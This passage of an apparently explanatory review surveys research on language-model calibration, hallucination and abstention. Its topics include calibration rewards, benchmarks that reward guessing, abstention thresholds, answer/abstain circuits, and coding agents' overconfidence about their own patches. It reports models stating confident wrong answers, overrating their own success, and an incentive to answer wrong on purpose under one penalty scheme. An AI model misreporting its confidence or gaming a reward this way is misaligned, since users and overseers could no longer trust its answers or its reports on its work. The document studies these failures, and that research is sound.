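Even that much change could have come from picking at random, choosing an implausible option or answering more erratically. On the multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that ruled out all three explanations on both sets. They usually moved to what had been their second choice, and their probabilities were no more spread out than before. But the models whose uncertainty Ackerman could measure were more likely to change uncertain answers and keep confident ones, even after being told that those were wrong. A model that could fully anticipate its answers would find the confident ones easiest to avoid.

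### What post-training does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models before any chatbot training. In a brief experiment, they also tested versions trained with human feedback, which looked very poorly calibrated. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward, so it can turn a small preference into near-certainty. Flattening the probabilities, with the same setting for three different tests, largely fixed the calibration. The training seemed to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it, though the researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that flattening couldn't fix.

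Reasoning models get more intensive training, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model therefore gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and nothing for admitting ignorance. Damani and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

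Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. A model with 63% accuracy would get all three scores by stating 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, training left accuracy about the same and raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

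### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer, and if $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer at 10% earns −0.01. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% and 0.19 at 10%. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

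$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$. Putting $q = p$ into the formula gives $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With the squared penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it wouldn't be enough with the logarithmic penalty that is common elsewhere in machine learning. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model honestly states that confidence, it would then earn $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0,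 so the model would score higher on hard questions by giving wrong answers on purpose.

The table compares the new reward with other sources of confidence. The rows for word probability, the probe and the separate classifier use the model trained in the ordinary way.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, training task | ECE, training task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
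| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Simple probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Word probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better there, so ordinary training had left useful information in the model that its stated percentages didn't reflect. Rescaling could have fixed the calibration of those probabilities, but it can't improve their AUROC, which was only 0.52 on mathematics. The simple probe had a fairly low calibration error but, like Model A in the earlier example,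 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

In these experiments, the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty.

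The improvement was smaller on new tasks, where the calibration error was still 0.21. When asked the same question several times, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence, with percentages that added up to more than 100%. An AUROC of 0.69 on the training task means that the model still gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one in about three of ten pairings. Average calibration on that task was nearly perfect, but many confident errors probably remained.

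*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and squared penalty, and also uses the confidence that a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Does a model know how recent its knowledge is?

A model that knew its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, could recognise later events as things it doesn't know about. Developers usually publish a cutoff, and models often repeat it when asked. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months beyond the published date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that give too early a cutoff while making up details about events well after their training ended.

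The question matters in finance, where people test a model's forecasts on past months and need to know whether it has already seen the outcomes. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version, the model chose a value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once labelled as a guess.

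The knowledge test used 1,340 facts. It left out figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's value, and it scored interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would earn only a third of the marks. Random guessing would get about 27% right. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 76% of these facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price in January 2021, then picked the correct answer, $55.51.

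This is the reverse of a confident error, and the multiple-choice format may explain part of the gap. Recognising a price in a list of four is easier than recalling it, so a model could choose the right figure without being able to recall it. The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%. The distinction between recognising and recalling matters little to someone running a financial test, because the model's "guess" still reflects the outcome.

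GPT-5 was much better at identifying when its knowledge ends. Its accuracy and its claims to know both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its published cutoff, and it said it didn't know any of the 231 later facts used to measure knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B did worse. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until early 2023. Its published cutoff is December 2023, so its claims ended closer to that date than to the point where its accuracy fell to chance.

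Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were the month before each event. This made GPT-5 less likely to say it knew the outcome, but it didn't remove the knowledge. Its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

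## Why do models answer when they do not know?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. In May 2025, researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, then a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Anyone who repeated the question would see from the different dates that the model was unsure, but each reply gave only a date, with no sign of doubt.

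Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". To abstain, a model needs a signal that its answer may be wrong and a way to turn that signal into a refusal. The spread of DeepSeek-V3's answers provided such a signal, but the model answered anyway.

### Facts that a model can only guess

Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns which text is likely. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so a model that has never read someone's birthday can only guess it.

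The researchers make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to write statements, and the other is to sort an even mix of true statements and random false ones. They prove that for a well-calibrated base model, roughly,

$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

If a model can do no better than a coin toss at sorting true statements from false ones on a subject, nearly everything it writes on that subject will be wrong. Under the theory, the share of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. This draws on Alan Turing's estimate that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if everything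 it read was true. Most country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The proof doesn't show that a finished chatbot must invent answers. A program would never invent one if it answered only from a fixed list and responded "I don't know" to every other question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that no model will reach 100% accuracy because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those.

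### Tests that pay for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10 and might well score a refusal below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers compare models on such scores and choose training methods that raise them.

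This shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from them. Damani and colleagues' training experiment provides part of the missing evidence. Rewarding their model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one left its stated confidence useless.

The 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions.

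| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The third row shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, and only about 6 of those were right. When it could decline, 43% of its answers were right. GPT-5-mini therefore had a useful signal of doubt, and the instruction determined whether it acted on that signal.

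AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% when it came out in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That is roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 refusals per hundred questions.

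Suppose another model answers 45% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to only 30% of the rest. It gets fewer questions right, but it gives about 17 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 38. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to set that cost and tell the model what it is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose $L$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

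$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is more than zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, an answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 90% needs 9. A threshold of zero has no penalty, as in ordinary marking.

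An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks, by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. This version also connects the rule to the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train honest percentages. Suppose that a model states a confidence $q$ and answers whenever $q$ exceeds the threshold, and that the examiner picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is

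$$qy + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[y - (q-y)^2\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model to state its confidence honestly is therefore the same as training it to abstain well at every threshold at once, provided it acts on the confidence it states.

Some national exams have penalized wrong answers for years. The newer part of the proposal is to state the rule in the prompt, and to do so in the main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test has little influence if nine other tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues admit a drawback, that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

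### What frontier models did with the rule

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a check in which the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know". The models' scores on SimpleQA, with no stated rule, imply these percentages of right, wrong and missing answers.

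| Model | One answer: right / wrong / none | With the check: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point. The result was less favourable for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 10 right answers for 19 wrong ones. The wrong answers that remained must include many self-consistent errors, which pass the check.

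Without the check, stating the rule in the prompt helped. With a penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

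### Abstaining more without following the rule

Small open models may not respond to the penalty for wrong answers at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia set, and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. With Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule and a 75% confidence threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

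Despite that figure, the models do not appear to have followed the rule. If they had, they should have abstained more at a threshold of 90% than at 50%, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points between those thresholds with the added line and by 5.5 without it. With the line, abstention was already 93% at the 50% threshold, which left little room for a rise. However, the rates for four other open models, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, also changed by at most 3.4 points. Wording made much more difference than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule, both with a threshold of 75%, produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and simply giving permission to abstain, without a threshold, produced 55%.

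Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure, unless its estimate of its chances has changed. Without the added line, models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on up to 40% of their questions.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being correct. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt contained the model's own answer, a statement that it had, say, an 80% probability of being correct, and the rule for when to abstain. At 80%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means always following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these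 two had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the other experiment did respond to the threshold. In both groups, a high abstention rate alone does little to show whether a model declines the right questions.

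### Inside the decision

In 2025, Anthropic described a mechanism in its own model, Claude, that can lead it to answer when it does not know. The model has a default circuit that leads to "can't answer", and recognising a name switches this circuit off. This usually works, because a model tends to know something about the people it has read about most. But it may have seen a scientist's name often without learning the title of any of their papers. If someone asks for a title, the familiar name can still switch off the circuit, and the model makes one up.

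Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and declining. Just before a model wrote its first token, the researchers took its highest score for any token that begins a refusal, such as the start of "Unsure", and its highest score for any other token. The difference is the margin:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

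A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.

Researchers measured this margin in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions: open questions with no definite answer, reading passages that don't contain the answer, and problems with a necessary document removed. Each set also included answerable questions. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still above zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models leaned towards answering them.

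The researchers put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) and each of the larger processing blocks between them to find which parts were responsible. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Gates on the parts that mattered resisted this pressure, while the others followed it. A median of 5.2% of the parts mattered. Those that pushed towards answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that pushed towards abstaining were mostly in later ones.

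Strengthening the abstaining parts by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from about 30% to 20%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions they leaned towards declining from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, but making the answering parts extremely strong nearly eliminated refusals.

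Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to abstain comes too late and is too weak to overturn the push to answer. But when they removed the parts that push the models to answer, the models answered more often, because those parts also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The model adds the contributions of these parts into a single margin, which loses some of the information in them. A small network trained to read the contributions separately and decide whether to abstain was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It declined 13% of the answerable questions instead of 32%. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions that were not in its training, by about 7 points on average. So these models contained information they could have used to make better decisions. The experiment covers only unanswerable questions, though, and doesn't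 test whether the same parts indicate when a model has learned a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

### Questions that have no answer

Researchers can use unanswerable questions to test abstention without working out what the model knows, because any definite answer is an error. AbstentionBench, a large collection from 2025, includes questions about the future, questions that rest on a false premise, and questions that leave out something the answer depends on. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining on these questions, as one would expect if the training rewards only correct final answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite AbstentionBench and other large tests as evidence that neither bigger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

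*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. A program splits real terms and names and recombines the pieces, producing inventions such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a historical event called "Battle for Wagner". It then discards any that appear in a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, leaving over 60,000 invented concepts. Some questions ask whether the thing exists, and others assume it does, for example by asking what it means or when it began. A second model judges whether the tested model abstained in each reply.

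Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters treated invented concepts as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. So in many cases, a model that can recognise an invented term will still define it for someone who seems to believe in it. This is probably because a question about meaning doesn't invite doubt about whether the term is real, so the model has to raise that doubt itself.

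When asked about invented concepts, Gemma 3 failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. But models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so Llama's low rate may partly reflect a general readiness to decline. The scoring may also be harsh on some replies. A model that works out what "hemophilia lymphoma" would mean from its two parts, without claiming that doctors use the term, could still count as failing to abstain.

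Outside the laboratory, the answer to a question has more often changed over time or depends on where someone lives. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers such cases. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. However, some presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

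In these cases, a caveat such as "this applies in England" or "this may have changed" would have been more useful than a refusal. Most benchmarks use right-or-wrong marking, which gives no credit for caveats either. Correct information online doesn't always help. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and faked images in circulation, and several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections.

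### What each remedy costs

A model can avoid every error by refusing every question, so the drawback of a remedy is the number of right answers it withholds. This number can be estimated from Moon's results. When the 12 open models had to answer everything, they got about 47% of the questions right. The table compares two ways of letting them abstain. The first is the prompt with the "I abstain" line. In the second, software rescales the model's P(True) score for its own answer and releases the answer only if the result exceeds the threshold.

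| Threshold | "I abstain" prompt: questions answered | Right answers withheld | Outside threshold: questions answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | about 87% | 46% | about 32% |
| 75% | 9% | about 84% | 17% | about 71% |
| 90% | 8% | about 86% | 4% | about 92% |

The prompt is easy to write, but at every threshold it made the models decline most of the questions they would have answered correctly. In one extreme case, OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, although it would have answered about 155 of them (32%) correctly.

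Software can apply a threshold consistently, so the second method always answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. At 50% it withheld far fewer right answers than the first and scored clearly higher. At 75% and 90% the two methods scored almost the same. So few answers exceeded those confidence levels that neither method could score much better than refusing everything.

Training is the other obvious remedy. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt, using about 2,300 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it declined about 95% of the questions that it would have got right and on which its rescaled confidence was above the threshold. The trained behavior was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply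 to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%.

A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity undid that training too. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than constant refusal at a 75% threshold only after training. These are small experiments on two models. Moon also cites work in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high. Such training may suit a company that needs the same level of caution everywhere, but each level would require a separate model.

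### Thresholds with a guarantee

The outside threshold in Moon's experiment comes with no promise about how many errors will get through. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that gives one. Someone first marks a model's answers to $n$ questions as right or wrong. For any threshold $\lambda$ on the model's confidence score, let $k(\lambda)$ be the number of these questions that the model would answer and get wrong. To keep the chance of a wrong answer to a new question at or below $\alpha$, the software uses the lowest threshold for which

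$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 marked questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong answers. Even if the model also gets a new, unmarked question wrong, there are at most 10 wrong answers among the 100 questions. If the new question comes from the same source as the rest, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that it is one of those answered wrongly is at most 10%.

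The guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence score is, but a poor score raises the threshold until the model refuses most questions, including many it would get right. The 10% limit applies to all questions, including those the model declines. A model that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong is therefore within the limit, although half its answers are wrong. Limiting the share of wrong answers among those the model gives requires a different calculation.

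In practice, the weak point is the assumption that new questions resemble the marked ones. Moon's outside threshold also depends on marked answers, though it is not a conformal method, and Moon tested it with marked answers from a different dataset than the new questions. After rescaling on TriviaQA, the software answered 29% of the PopQA questions at a threshold of 75%, and scored worse than if it had refused them all. After rescaling on PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA. A conformal threshold's guarantee would no longer apply under the same shift.

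Even when the assumption holds, confident errors limit what a score threshold can achieve. Suppose a model gives its highest possible score to wrong answers on 8% of questions, but errors are allowed on only 5%. Any threshold that accepts answers with the highest score also accepts these errors, so the model can stay within 5% only by refusing every question.

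## Can an AI agent tell whether it will succeed or has succeeded?

When a model judges its answer to a factual question, the answer is already finished. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may take dozens of steps to read files, change code, run commands and respond to the results. Its success depends on the whole sequence and on things outside the model, such as whether a change in one file breaks something in another.

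An agent's confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of being right and one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success is $0.98^{40}$, about 45%. But an agent can notice a wrong step and undo it, which raises its chances by an unknown amount. A useful estimate has to account for the agent's ability to recover from mistakes as well as its accuracy on each step.

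An agent's estimate of its success has different uses depending on when it is made. Before the work starts, it can help someone decide whether to give the agent the task. A low estimate partway through could be a reason to stop the attempt, and a low estimate at the end could be a reason for a person to check the result.

### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested estimates at all three points. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which each task is a change to a real software project. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and each model estimated the chance that an agent built on it would succeed. This extends Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the chance that a model knows an answer,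 to the chance that an agent completes a task.

Before the work began, the model could read the task description and the project's files. It then assessed the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and afterwards reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes). The estimating agents could read files but not run tests. This kept them from seeing the result, but also removed the check a programmer would normally use first.

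The table gives each model's average estimate in per cent, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Before the work | 70 (0.62) | 99 (0.53) | 64 (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 (0.53) | 87 (0.49) | 58 (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63 (0.51) | 80 (0.64) | 37 (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47 (0.53) | 67 (0.64) | 17 (0.52) |
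| Finished patch | 73 (0.58) | 77 (0.51) | 61 (0.55) |
| Finished patch, told to look for bugs | 61 (0.55) | 62 (0.57) | 47 (0.64) |

Every average estimate was too high except Claude's 17%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. A model would have had a better Brier score by stating its overall success rate every time than it got from any of its estimates before or after the work, but it would have needed to know that rate first.

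Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in its successes (46 points) than in its failures (38). GPT's drop in confidence cut its calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19, because its average estimate moved closer to 35%, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Gemini's later estimates had a somewhat better AUROC of 0.64, though this is based on only 22 successes.

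Claude's average estimate rose from 17% when the attempt was three-quarters done to 61% for the finished patch. A patch leaves out the false starts and error messages in the record of the attempt, so a reviewer who sees only the patch may find it convincing simply because it is tidy.

That would also help explain why all three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, when they had more information. The difference isn't statistically significant for any single model. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 beforehand (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 afterwards (0.42 to 0.67). Three small differences in the same direction are suggestive, but if there were no real effect, all three models would still do better beforehand one time in eight.

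One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as getting a setting's exact name right without a reference to look it up in. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic "seems sound", but the patch failed.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for the final review. They told the model that its job was to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch didn't handle, and then give an estimate. Previously, they had asked it whether the patch was correct. The change made the review longer and raised its average cost from $0.23 to $0.52.

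For example, one patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added a book identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the program handled other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of succeeding. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the program's output. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

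But the prompt doesn't always have this effect. In another failed task, which involved a fault in a login service, the ordinary reviewer gave 92% and the bug-hunting reviewer still gave 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer found problems but dismissed them as minor.

On average, the prompt reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. When most attempts fail, a prompt can reduce the error just by lowering all the estimates, which brings them closer to the success rate. To find out whether this prompt did more than that, the researchers compared how much it lowered estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

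| | Average drop, patches that passed | Average drop, patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the drops are almost equal, so the prompt made the model more pessimistic without making it better at spotting bad patches. Platt scaling, the rescaling method described earlier, reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-hunting prompt, and it needs no extra review. But rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58, so GPT's estimates would still be a poor way to choose which patches to check.

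For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for patches that failed than for patches that passed, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Rescaling the estimates can't raise AUROC, so the search for bugs may have turned up real information. The evidence is weak, however, because with 100 tasks the difference in how far estimates fell for failed and passing patches wasn't statistically significant for either model.

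The choice of prompt still matters if a team has no marked results to rescale the estimates with. If the team accepted every patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 70%, it would accept 72% of the failing patches with the ordinary review prompt and 45% with the bug-hunting prompt.

Asking all three models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, they agreed before the work on whether an attempt would pass or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Nearly all the estimates were high, so agreement added almost no information. With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, which made disagreement a more useful sign of doubt, but only 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

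Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches did succeed more often in the main experiment, but both models overestimated how often either set would succeed.

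### What a model learns from costly failures

Experience of failure ought to make an overconfident model less confident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this with a game about work contracts. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to succeed at 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but showed no such trend among Llama and GPT models.

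In the game, a model is offered nine Python tasks, one at a time. It earns $1 if it accepts a task and succeeds, loses $1 if it accepts and fails, and neither earns nor loses money if it declines. The earlier offers, the model's solutions and their results stay in the prompt. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and ran the game 512 times.

By Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a penalty of 1, a model that only cares about average profit should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the tasks it can do and a share $a_f$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

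$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f).$$

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per game.

Suppose a model's estimates have an AUROC of about 0.6 and are all so high that it accepts 95% of the tasks it can do and 90% of those it can't. It earns 2.5 cents per contract. With the same ranking of tasks but a stricter cut-off, it might accept 60% of the tasks it can do and 40% of those it can't, and earn 10 cents per contract. A model can therefore earn more with experience without getting any better at distinguishing the tasks it can do from those it can't.

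That is mostly what happened with the models that improved, notably GPT-4.5 and several Claude Sonnet models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed around zero. More capable models didn't always learn better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

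Even the models that became more selective kept predicting success more than half the time, although they had been able to do only half of the earlier tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of its chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, and found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. The models earned less than they could have mainly because those estimates were too high.

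The researchers had to switch off reasoning in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task while reasoning, before deciding whether to accept it. The results therefore don't show how reasoning models would do in the game.

### Confidence during the work

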